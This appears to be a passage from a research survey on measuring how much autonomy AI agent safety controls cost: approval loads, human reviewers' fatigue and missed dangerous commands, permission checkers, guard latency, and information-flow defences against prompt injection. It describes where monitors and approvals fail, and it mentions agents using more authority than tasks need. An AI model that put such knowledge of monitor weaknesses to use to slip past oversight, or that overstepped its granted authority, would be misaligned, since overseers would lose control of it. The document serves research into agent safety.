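HITL load counts only completed tasks, so failing a task can lower an agent's load. If the agent in the five-task example had also failed task D, its load would have dropped from 6 to 2. This happens in practice. With GPT-4o, FIDES had the lowest load of the four designs, 7.8 compared with 59.4 for Basic, but it completed only 56.3% of the tasks, compared with 72.2% for Basic.

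Completing more tasks can also raise the load. With GPT-5, FIDES completed more tasks than Basic-IFC at every value of k that Kolluri and colleagues report, yet its load was slightly higher (41.3 against 40.4). FIDES finished some of the extra tasks with human help, and those approvals added to its load.

Dividing the number of approvals by the number of completed tasks corrects the comparison for GPT-5, giving 0.54 approvals per completed task for FIDES and 0.58 for Basic-IFC. It doesn't correct the comparison for GPT-4o, where FIDES still looks far better than Basic-IFC (0.14 against 0.85), possibly because the tasks FIDES failed would have needed the most approvals.

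TCR@k avoids the problem because its denominator includes every task, so a failure can never raise it. With GPT-4o and no human help, FIDES finished 50.3% of tasks and Basic 28.0%. With one approval allowed per task, FIDES reached 54.6% and Basic 63.1%. Which design is better therefore depends on how many interruptions the user will accept, and a single load figure can't show that. (The choice of k also matters when comparing with an undefended agent: earlier papers set TCR@0 for the defended agent against what was in effect TCR@∞ for the undefended one.)

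### What if the human says no?

Both measures assume that the human approves every action in a successful run. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how people answer such requests. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them legitimate and half in breach of a restriction the user had stated. For example, a user had allowed the agent to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent asked to send a file built from the raw invoices. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

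| What the prompt showed | Violations approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 s |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 s |

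People who saw more information caught more violations, but they took longer and refused slightly more legitimate requests. (The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.)

Even small refusal rates add up over a task. If a task needs four approvals and each legitimate request has an independent 8.3% to 14.2% chance of being refused, all four will go through only 54% to 71% of the time. TCR@4 would then overstate how many tasks get finished, unless the agent could recover from a refusal. The overstatement is probably smaller in everyday use, because half the requests in this experiment were violations, which gave people good reason to be suspicious. At a refusal rate of 3%, about what Anthropic reports for Claude Code, all four approvals would go through 89% of the time.

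### Human time instead of stops

HITL load gives a glance at a prompt and an hour spent reviewing a contract the same weight. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose several measures that would separate them, though they have not yet collected any data with them:

- Ratification burden is the number of seconds of human time per authorised action.
- The over-escalation rate is the share of task episodes in which the agent escalated although the policy allowed it to act alone.
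- Escalation precision is the share of escalations in which the human changed the outcome or confirmed a boundary where approval was mandatory.
- Escalation recall is the share of episodes requiring escalation in which the agent did escalate before acting.

A large difference in the number of stops can be much smaller when measured in human time. With o3-mini, Basic needed 48.2 approvals and Prudentia 16.4, a ratio of almost three to one. Suppose people took 16.3 seconds to answer each of Basic's simple prompts, the median for the shortest prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues, and 38.6 seconds to answer each of Prudentia's rarer questions, which require reading a log. The totals would be 13.1 and 10.6 minutes, a ratio of about 1.2 to one. This is only an illustration because the times come from a different experiment, but an endorsement plausibly needs more reading than an approval.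 Human-seconds still leave out the time an agent spends waiting for an answer.

Escalation precision measures whether the stop was useful, but Armesto and Kolb define it generously. If a rule requires approval for every payment, a person who approves all of them without reading still produces a precision of 100%. A narrower measure, the share of escalations that changed the outcome, avoids this problem but has the opposite weakness, because a careless reviewer changes nothing and so makes necessary escalations look unnecessary. In the AgentDojo runs this share is zero by construction, since the human always approves. The over-escalation rate doesn't depend on the reviewer's care, but somebody has to decide independently which actions the agent could have taken alone, and this labelling is difficult for the same reasons as it is for false-block rates.

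*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) compares the expected cost of acting alone with the cost of asking a human. Let p be the probability that the agent is right, L the cost of the human's labour when the agent asks, and E the cost of an error. Acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p) × E and asking costs L, so the agent should ask whenever p is below 1 − L/E. If a question takes a person 30 seconds to answer and a mistake takes two minutes to fix, the threshold is 75%. If a mistake would take ten hours to fix, it is 99.9%. By this standard, a stop counts as over-escalation only if p was above the threshold. The formula assumes that the human's answer is always right and that L is the same for every question.

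DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also found that models differ widely in how readily they ask. They gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals, told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. That accuracy was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which is from the same family. A company that swaps one model for another may therefore see many more stops even though its safety controls haven't changed. This is another reason to hold the model fixed when measuring how much autonomy a control takes away.

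### When more stops save time

A stop can also save work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied confirmations, which are pauses in which a user checks the agent's progress. Checking after every step takes too long, but if the user checks only at the end, an early mistake spoils everything after it and the user has to search the whole history to find it.

Zhou and colleagues calculate the schedule that minimises the expected time. For each possible next checkpoint, they add the time to confirm the result and the expected time to find the first wrong step and redo the work from there. To get that expected time, they weight the time for each possible first wrong step by its probability. They then work backward from the end of the task to find the best next checkpoint from every position. Checks come earlier when a step often fails or takes long to redo.

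In a test of the schedule, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the extra stops cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. Each check took 38% less time because the user had fewer steps to review. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the extra stops. Measured by HITL load, the agent would be less autonomous with the extra stops, because the human intervenes more often.

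Extra checks cut the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. The simulated agent was also poor by current standards. The schedule was designed for an agent that got each step right only 87.5% to 93% of the time, and six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. With a more reliable agent, most checks would find nothing and the best schedule would include fewer of them. The checks also covered mistakes of any kind. A safety control that asks only about dangerous actions might not catch the ordinary errors that made these stops worthwhile.

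### Approval without attention

Each escalation uses some of the reviewer's attention, and people who answer many prompts may have less left for the next one. To test how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no real effect if approved.

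The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's permission checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat.

Human review would have added very little to the checker. Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of those. Using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

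The study probably understates how carefully people review prompts in their own work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues stopped 45% of violations even with the shortest prompt, but their only task was to judge requests, half of which were bad. The testers' situation was closer to normal use, because they were working on a coding task and saw one bad prompt among many routine ones.

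The decline from 17% to 5% may also have causes other than fatigue. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the beginning. To rule this out, a study would have to randomize how many prompts people see before the dangerous one.

Anthropic, which sells the product, used these results to justify making auto mode the default. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many legitimate actions the checker would have blocked in the same sessions. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed that constant approval prompts don't produce safe behaviour but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past auto mode. The study's human baseline is a typical reviewer, and a careful one could do far better. In March 2026 Anthropic had called an earlier version of the checker "arguably a regression" for someone who manually approves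 every action with care.

### What an approval rate shows

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March report and 97% according to its August report. Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many people approve by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence for this, because if only one prompt in a hundred deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, just one percentage point less than someone who approved everything without looking. The rise might mean that users became less careful, that the agent proposed fewer bad actions, or that the people still using manual approval were a different group.

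The same users accept only 61% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so people evidently do refuse things when they have something to decide. Some of these refusals probably have nothing to do with safety, because a plan comes before the work, describes the whole task and often involves a matter of taste. Still, a plan review changes what happens next about 13 times as often as a permission prompt does (39% against 3%), so it is a much better use of an interruption by the changed-outcome measure.

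Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for growing carelessness in public data from the code-sharing site GitHub. They followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not just become more lenient in general.

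Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, because reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But a reviewer who finds less to correct will also approve more and comment less, and all four of the main agents received updates during the period. Without an independent measure of code quality, the data can't distinguish carelessness from justified trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, similarly warns that repeated approval of individual prompts may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, so a product shouldn't treat it as consent to the same action in future.

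Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose better evidence: how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and how many planted errors they catch. If the logs show that reviewers accept everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as one that acts alone and only sometimes asks for help, even if its settings require approval for every material action. The approval step in such a deployment still interrupts the agent but provides little protection.

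Users who tire of prompts can also turn them off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not made the command's effect clear. One prompt showed that the agent wanted to run a setup script but not what the script would do. A log from a session without prompts contains no escalations, so the agent appears highly autonomous even though the control has been removed.

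Fewer interventions can also reflect a better agent. Among Anthropic staff, interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Carelessness therefore probably doesn't explain the whole decline, although these figures include every kind of intervention, not just those a safety control required.

### How much to escalate

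If each prompt makes the next review worse, asking about everything may be less safe than asking selectively. Turan (2026) explores this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to include many hard cases. The paper reports both measurements and a simulation, which are very different kinds of evidence.

Turan measured how far three reviewers agreed about risk. The reviewers were language models instructed to play different characters, and each labelled every action as safe, in need of approval, or to be blocked. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The most pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, and the most cautious labelled 45 safe. This result shows that a model's judgement of risk depends on its instructions, but it is little evidence of how often people disagree.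 It also suggests that an over-escalation rate could change considerably depending on who labels the actions.

The claim that safety peaks below full escalation comes from the simulation. Turan assumed that a reviewer is perfect for a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. When that number was 25, the reviewer reached the floor at the 65th review. The safest setting then sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent.

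This peak results from the assumption that the reviewer tires. If the reviewer's reliability stayed constant, sending another dangerous action for review could only increase the chance of stopping it, and full escalation would be safest. Turan acknowledges this limit and proposes a study with people as the next step.

Anthropic's testers provide a rough check on the assumption. They were far from perfect at the start, when they stopped 17% of the dangerous actions they were asked about, but their performance did decline, to 5%. If the prompts caused the whole decline, a control that asked rarely enough to keep reviewers at 17% would stop more dangerous actions than one that asked about everything and left them at 5%, provided its questions covered more than about 29% of the dangerous actions (5 ÷ 17). A checker that is even moderately good at picking out dangerous actions could meet that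 condition, but either control would still let most dangerous actions through.

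## Delay and the length of uninterrupted work

A safety control can slow an agent down without blocking any of its actions. Machine delay is the time a program spends checking an action, and human delay is the time between the agent's request and a person's answer. The two can differ by a factor of a thousand, so a single figure for "added latency" that combines them is of little use. The program's check also uses tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

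### Seconds for a program, minutes for a person

StepGuard is a small model that reviews each tool call before it runs. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, timed it on AgentDojo with every call inspected. One check took 599.9 milliseconds on average, and the agent needed 4.22 checks per task:

599.9 ms × 4.22 = 2.53 seconds per task

This was 7.24% of the total task time, so an average task lasted about 35 seconds. Two rival guards took about 0.9 seconds per check. (Time per task can flatter a guard that ends tasks early, since it then has fewer calls to check.)

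Checking would take up a smaller percentage of the time in slower work. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions of Claude Code and Codex from 43 developers. The agents averaged 4.3 minutes and 10.8 tool calls per request. At StepGuard's speed, checking those calls would take 6.5 seconds, or about 2.5% of the time. The true share would probably be somewhat higher, because coding sessions contain much more text to check.

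In the invented 50-action task from the first section, StepGuard would take 30 seconds in total to check all 50 actions. The single approval took 20 minutes, which is 40 times as long. Any approval that took more than 30 seconds would have delayed the task more than all the checks combined. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues collected, the median gap before a user's next message was 1.4 minutes. Those gaps include reading, thinking and time away from the desk, so they are only a rough guide to how long approvals take.

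A person who is already watching can be faster than the checks. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) gives intervention times of 23.9 and 13.8 seconds for people working alongside a web agent. Waiting for a person is therefore the main source of delay mainly when people do something else while the agent works, which is much of the reason for having an agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* criticizes manual approval because users can't start a large task and walk away.

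Checking also uses tokens. StepGuard generated 195.5 tokens per check, or about 825 per task. Each check is nearly as long as a coding agent's typical step (a median of 214 tokens in the TraceLab data), but StepGuard is a small model whose tokens are cheap to produce. Users may not be billed for these tokens. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for the tokens that auto mode's checker uses, which moved the expense from the users to the company.

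Human delay can also increase the computing bill. Providers keep a session's processed text in a cache for a limited time and charge about a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. If the user takes too long, the cache expires and the model must process the whole session again. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, 97.5% of the input came from the cache when the agent continued after a tool result, but only 84.4% when it continued after a user's message. For a typical context of 119,000 tokens, at the prices they list for Claude Opus, an expired cache raises the cost of the next step from about 6 cents to at least 60. A long wait for an approval should have the same effect.

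### When a check holds up the work

A check delays an agent only if the agent has to wait for it. Codex runs routine actions inside its sandbox without review, so they aren't delayed. In OpenAI's snapshot, 7.2% of actions went to review, which would be about four in a 50-action task. A guard such as StepGuard can also audit a run after it finishes, which adds no delay but can't stop any of the actions in that run.

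An agent waiting for approval of one action may be able to work on another. The time lost is the length of the wait minus the time spent on useful work during it. If the agent in the 50-action task had spent 12 of the 20 minutes on work that didn't need the data file, the approval would have delayed the pull request by 8 minutes. A log that records only when each request was made and answered would still show 20 minutes.

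A check that takes too long may time out without returning a decision. OpenAI reports these timeouts to the agent separately from denials and tells it that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. Researchers should also record timeouts separately, because counting them as denials would make a slow reviewer look overcautious. A faster server might fix slow reviews, but it would not make a reviewer less cautious.

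How much a delay matters depends on the job. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and found that 66% of deployed systems could take minutes or longer to respond. Some of the teams they interviewed ran requests in hourly or overnight batches, where 2.53 seconds of checking would go unnoticed. But teams that build voice agents struggle to keep up with human conversation, and that delay could ruin their product.

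### Average delay and rare long waits

Delays are very uneven. The table shows two kinds that Zhu and colleagues measured. The second is the part of a Codex tool call's duration not spent running the tool itself. It can include approval, scheduling and starting a command line.

| | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap before the user's next message | 1.4 min | 46.7 min | 20.6 min | 13.9 h |
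| Overhead per Codex tool call | 0.13 s | 1.11 s | 0.24 s | 10.0 s |

In both rows the mean is above the 90th percentile, so more than nine waits in ten were shorter than the mean. Most calls had almost no overhead, but one in a hundred had ten seconds or more, so the mean overhead of 1.11 seconds does not represent a small, steady delay on every call. Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals, by a human or a program, cause the long waits, but they can't identify the cause from their logs.

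Permission checkers can produce the same pattern by design. In Anthropic's test of auto mode on real traffic, about one in twelve legitimate actions had to wait for the slow second stage as well as the fast first one.

Long waits that are rare for any one action can be common over a whole task. If each action has an independent 1% chance of a long wait, a task of 50 actions has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or roughly 40%, chance of at least one. A useful report of delay would therefore give the median, a high percentile such as the 99th, and the total per task. The mean is still needed to calculate the total time lost, which is the mean multiplied by the number of actions, but it doesn't describe what a user will usually experience.

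### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Another approach is to measure how long the agent works without a person. Anthropic did this in its February 2026 study of autonomy by timing each turn in all interactive Claude Code sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns got longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell slightly, to about 42 minutes in February. Anthropic suggests that the fall was partly because the number of users had doubled since January, and partly because people had gone back from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

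*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in independent data from almost 18,000 sessions, shared by open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. For Claude Code, the median turn was about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Both studies support the claim that agents sometimes work alone for most of an hour, but not that they usually do. In Anthropic's data, nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same.

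Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupted the agent more than new users did, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. The experienced users also more often let every action run without approval. Anthropic attributes this pattern to people watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. If so, switching off approval prompts removes escalations but shifts some of the human's work into interruptions, which a count of escalations would not include.

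The agent also ends turns itself. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap grew as tasks became more complex. Baumann and colleagues found instead that users interrupted more often (3.5% to 5.2% of turns) than the agent asked for clarification (about 3%). The two groups of users differ, and the studies may also have counted different things as clarification. Only 13% of the stops that Anthropic sorted by reason were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. A definition limited to those would leave out most of the stops, including the common ones in which Claude Code offered a choice between approaches.

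### Nine times longer between interruptions

Anthropic published a much larger effect in August 2026, when auto mode became the default. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that, across all Claude Code usage, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The article doesn't define an interruption or state whether it compares the same people on similar tasks. It also doesn't give the two times behind the ratio, so the change could be from 20 seconds to 3 minutes or from 5 minutes to 45.

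The figure is plausible because auto mode is designed to remove most approval prompts. Suppose an agent under manual approval stops nine times an hour, eight times for approval and once for another reason. Without the approval stops, it stops once an hour, so the time between stops grows ninefold.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex sessions with OpenAI's automatic reviewer stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. That ratio counts only approvals. If a control cut the eight hourly approvals in the example by a factor of 200 and left the one other stop unchanged, the agent would work about 8.7 times longer between stops of any kind. The same control could therefore be reported as a 200-fold or an 8.7-fold improvement, so the larger Codex figure doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer preserves more autonomy than Anthropic's.

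More time between interruptions doesn't mean proportionally more work. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users among its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests, which is far less than a ninefold increase. Even that difference may partly reflect who chose to adopt auto mode. Users can also benefit without long runs. Vorwerck interviewed an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who works in bursts of about twenty minutes and values auto mode because it is much faster than answering prompts.

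### Longer runs without a cheaper control

Running time depends on much more than the control. In the 50-action task, suppose the approval came after 20 minutes of work, with 10 minutes left to do. The longest uninterrupted stretch would be 20 minutes with the control and 30 without it. A model that worked at half the speed, with the same approval step, would have a longest stretch of 40 minutes. By this measure, the slow agent with the control is more autonomous than the fast agent without it, even though only the slow agent needs a person's approval.

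Speed improvements have the opposite effect. Anthropic sells a fast mode that makes one of its models write 2.5 times as fast. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, the model's own output took up about 40% of the time spent on a request, and tools took most of the rest. With that split, fast mode would shorten a 45-minute turn to about 34 minutes, even though nobody had restricted the agent. Agents that divide work among several copies of themselves also finish sooner.

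Users may also start giving the agent harder tasks, which take longer under any control. The people who use an agent most are not a random sample. Those who reach 750 sessions have presumably had good experiences with it, and may have projects that are easier to automate or more tolerance for risk. None of the product figures above come from a test that assigned the control at random or ran the same model on the same tasks with and without the control.

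Runs can also be long because the agent is failing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague where to find a code repository. It sent the question to the wrong person, then spent 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes, and the agent never copied the repository. Measured by elapsed time alone, this would count as one of the longer stretches of independent work. Wang and colleagues distinguish the length a task requires from the length it takes, because repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty.

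### Running time and task difficulty

Newspaper readers may have seen times much longer than 45 minutes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. This estimate measures the difficulty of the tasks by human working time, not how long the model ran. A model could finish a task that takes a person five hours in twenty minutes.

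Anthropic compares this five-hour estimate with its own figure of 42 minutes. It warns that the two are not directly comparable, but still treats them together as evidence of a deployment overhang. The gap is weak evidence for this, since a fast agent with complete freedom would also show one. Anthropic's better argument is that the longest turns grew smoothly between October and January instead of jumping when new models came out. If the models' ability had been the limit, each release should have lengthened those turns suddenly. But as Anthropic acknowledges, harder tasks and product improvements could also have produced smooth growth.

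### Ten steps before a human steps in

Counting steps instead of minutes removes the effect of model speed. The best-known figure of this kind comes from a survey by Pan and colleagues, which found that 68% of deployed agents run for at most ten steps before a human intervenes, and 47% for fewer than five. They received 306 responses between July and October 2025 and kept the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use. Sixty of those answered the question about steps. The paper's summary gives the 68% as "at most 10" steps, but its main text says fewer than 10.

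A limit of ten actions would stop the 50-action task four times before it finished. These stops would add under 6 minutes to the 30-minute task if each answer took 1.4 minutes, and 80 minutes if each took 20.

However, the 68% figure does not measure how much work safety controls interrupt. Builders told Pan and colleagues that they limit steps because problems are complex, agents' plans are unpredictable and long runs are slow. Most of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also gave their agents a fixed sequence of tasks, and a ten-step limit does not interrupt an agent whose whole job takes eight steps.

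The sample is also small, with 60 answers, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 79%. That interval does not account for the fact that many respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks. Pan and colleagues ask readers not to treat their results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The answers are more than a year old and predate the automatic reviewers that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in 2026.

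## Tasks and tools the agent no longer gets

Blocks, escalations and delays leave a record in the log because each begins with an action the agent proposed. A control can also narrow the agent's scope before the agent proposes anything, which leaves no record. An administrator may remove a tool in advance, the agent may learn not to try certain actions, or users may stop giving it certain jobs.

Tu and Tu trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to use no more authority than a task needs. Their reward formula gives 0.60 for finishing a task and subtracts 0.75 times the severity of any blocked action. The share of test runs in which the agent succeeded but used more authority than the task needed fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the agent finished 99% of its tasks. The restraint barely hindered the agent there, because reviewers had set out in advance how much authority each task needed. If a developer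 took the blocks from a permission checker that often errs, the agent would learn from the same reward to avoid legitimate actions too. The checker would then block fewer actions, so it would seem to have improved.

Users also learn which jobs a control blocks and stop delegating them. Suppose they give an agent 100 jobs a week, 20 of which end in a deployment. A new policy forbids deployment, so the agent finishes 80. A month later, the users do those 20 jobs themselves and delegate only the other 80, all of which the agent finishes. Its completion rate has risen from 80% to 100%, though it still finishes 80 jobs a week.

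### How removing tools lowers the false-block rate

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a security system in which the agent starts with a single tool that only loads groups of other tools. The agent can't call a tool it hasn't loaded. Fokou says this also protects against false blocks, because when the agent has loaded no tools it proposes no actions, so the false positive rate is "structurally 0%".

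The rate in that case is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Calling it 0% gives an agent that can do nothing the same score as an agent whose checker never makes a mistake. The main agent in Parallax loses little, since it can load more tools when it needs them. Its sub-agents have only the tools the main agent chose when it created them, so a sub-agent whose job turns out to need another tool gets stuck, and the log shows no block.

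Removing only some tools can also lower the share of proposed actions that a control blocks. In its strictest configuration, Parallax blocked 18 of 50 legitimate test actions, or 36%. A classifier caused 14 of these blocks by mistaking file writes, deletions, emails and web requests for attacks. Suppose those 14 were the only test actions of these kinds, and an administrator removed the tools for them. The agent would then propose 36 actions and the system would block 4, or 11%, but the agent would still carry out the same 32 actions. The share of the 50 required actions that the agent could not carry out would be 36% in both cases.

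Fokou also reduced the false blocks without removing any tools. The default configuration sends the troublesome kinds of action to a language model instead of the classifier. It blocked none of the 50 but let through 3 of 280 attacks, while the strict configuration let through none.

### Comparing controls by what they permit

Two controls can sometimes be ranked exactly without a number. Let P(A) be the set of all action sequences that an agent can carry out under control A without a human's help. Control A is less restrictive than control B if P(A) contains every sequence in P(B) and at least one more:

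P(B) ⊊ P(A)

The definition uses sequences of actions because the safety of an action can depend on what came before it. Applying the definition also doesn't require judging which tasks matter, because for any task, A permits every way of doing it that B permits.

*Trident* (2026) describes a defence whose policies can be ranked by how restrictive they are. Each policy is a finite automaton, a set of states in which every permitted tool call leads to a next state. The paper's example of an office agent has three policies, each more restrictive than the one before. The company's policy permits payments of up to $5,000 to any of three approved vendors. The policy for one task permits a single such payment. The policy in force when that task starts permits no payment until the agent has looked up the vendor in trusted records.

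Most pairs of real safety controls can't be ranked by strictness, because each control allows something the other restricts. By default, Codex runs local commands freely inside its sandbox but needs approval to use the network. Claude Code's auto mode sends both kinds of action to its permission checker, so it may block a command that Codex would run and allow a download that Codex would hold for approval.

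In a simpler case, an agent can read a confidential file and send emails, and the only danger is that it sends an email after reading the file. Control A removes the file and control B removes email. Both are safe, but each permits something the other forbids. Control C, the best possible control, tracks whether the agent has read the file and forbids email only after that. It permits everything A and B permit, as well as sending an email first and reading the file afterwards.

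Control C is what engineers call a maximally permissive supervisor. The term comes from supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s for systems such as automated factories. Their supervisor must prevent every forbidden sequence of events while allowing as much as possible. It can disable only some events, so it sometimes has to act before the forbidden event itself. For example, a control can't stop strangers from copying a file once the agent has published it, so if copying is forbidden, the control has to forbid publication.

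Ramadge and Wonham proved that if the supervisor sees every event and any safe supervisor exists, there is a single most permissive one, because the sequences permitted by two safe supervisors can be combined and enforced by another safe supervisor. This fails when the supervisor sees only some events. If a control can't detect whether the agent has read the file, C is impossible. A and B are then each as permissive as a safe control can be, and neither is better. Labels in information-flow control can restore some autonomy because they supply this kind of missing information.

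In principle, any restrictions that a real control shares with the maximally permissive supervisor are necessary to enforce the safety rule, and the rest are avoidable. But calculating this supervisor requires a full model of the agent's surroundings and an exact list of forbidden sequences. Neither is realistic for an agent that can run any program on a company's servers at the request of users who leave permissions unstated.

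Counting permitted tools or actions doesn't measure how much a control limits an agent, because a tool's value depends on the tasks people want done with it. A banking agent loses most of its usefulness without its payment tool, but may lose none without ten calendar tools. The count also depends on how engineers happened to divide up the functions, since a single tool that runs shell commands can replace dozens of narrower ones.

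### Tasks whose steps depend on untrusted data

Information-flow defences make one kind of task especially hard. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the paper that introduced FIDES, define it formally. Let S(t, d) be the set of action sequences that correctly complete task t when the user's data, such as emails and files, are in state d. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence is correct for every possible d:

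⋂ S(t, d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d

A task is data-dependent if the content of the data determines which tool calls the agent should make, and data-independent otherwise. Sending the top three emails to a colleague on Slack is data-independent. It takes the same two tool calls whatever the emails contain, because the agent can pass their text along in a variable without reading it. Sending a summary is also data-independent, provided that a separate model with no tools writes the summary. Creating a calendar event only if one of the emails requests a meeting is data-dependent, because the emails determine whether the agent should make the second call.

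A strict information-flow policy prevents untrusted text from influencing the choice of a consequential action. Data-dependent tasks often require that influence, so the policy hinders them even when nobody is attacking. In CaMeL, a defence of this kind, one model writes a complete program from the user's request before any data has been read. A second model extracts values from the data, and a policy denies calls that depend on untrusted values. FIDES lets the planning model read hidden text, but the policy then blocks most consequential actions.

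An agent can regain some of these tasks if its planner receives very small amounts of information from untrusted data. For the meeting request, Costa and colleagues have the isolated model answer only yes or no. The planner learns one bit, which is too little to carry an attacker's instructions, and can then create the event without reading the email. Trident allows more bits but limits the total. If untrusted data may reveal at most β bits through answers and σ bits through signals such as failed calls, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action. With GPT-4.1 and attacks present, Trident completed 54.2% of the runs on its own benchmark with no limit on either kind of information. Replaying those runs with a limit of 32 bits on each gave an estimate of 49.0%.

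For a request such as "do what this email says", no policy can reliably tell what the user wanted from what an attacker added, whatever the budget, because the user has specified only where to look.

### How much of each kind is lost

Costa and colleagues classified 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as data-dependent, most of them in banking and messaging. The table shows their results for OpenAI's o1 model without attacks. The undefended agent had no policy checks, and FIDES had no human to approve exceptions.

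| Type of work | Data-dependent tasks | Completed, undefended | Completed, FIDES | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5.0% | 70.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 points |
| Travel | 10.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% | 14.0 points |
| Messaging | 42.9% | 87.6% | 54.3% | 33.3 points |
| Banking | 43.8% | 96.2% | 56.2% | 40.0 points |

In every row, the loss is within about ten points of the share of data-dependent tasks. Some of the loss occurs before any policy is enforced. In banking, hiding the text alone lowered completion from 96.2% to 78.8%, presumably because the model had trouble working with variables.

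An agent can also pass a task by a lucky guess, which hides some of the loss. One task asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. In a run with GPT-4o, FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions, so the agent judged by the amounts alone, changed the password and passed.

More recent tests found larger losses in task completion. *Trident* compares several defences on the same 20 data-dependent tasks, with attacks present. Under CaMeL and FIDES, without approvals, agents completed 13.7% to 21.9% of the runs, compared with 52.7% to 64.4% under Trident. With no attacks present, GPT-4.1 completed 82.5% of all 97 tasks undefended, 42.3% under CaMeL and 25.8% under FIDES.

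Data-dependent tasks can't account for all of that loss. The twenty data-dependent tasks make up 20.6% of the benchmark, so failing every one would lower the score by at most 20.6 points, but CaMeL lost 40.2 points and FIDES lost 56.7. Data-independent tasks must therefore account for at least about half of CaMeL's loss and nearly two-thirds of FIDES's. Strict defences fail data-dependent tasks at the highest rate, but most tasks in this benchmark are data-independent.

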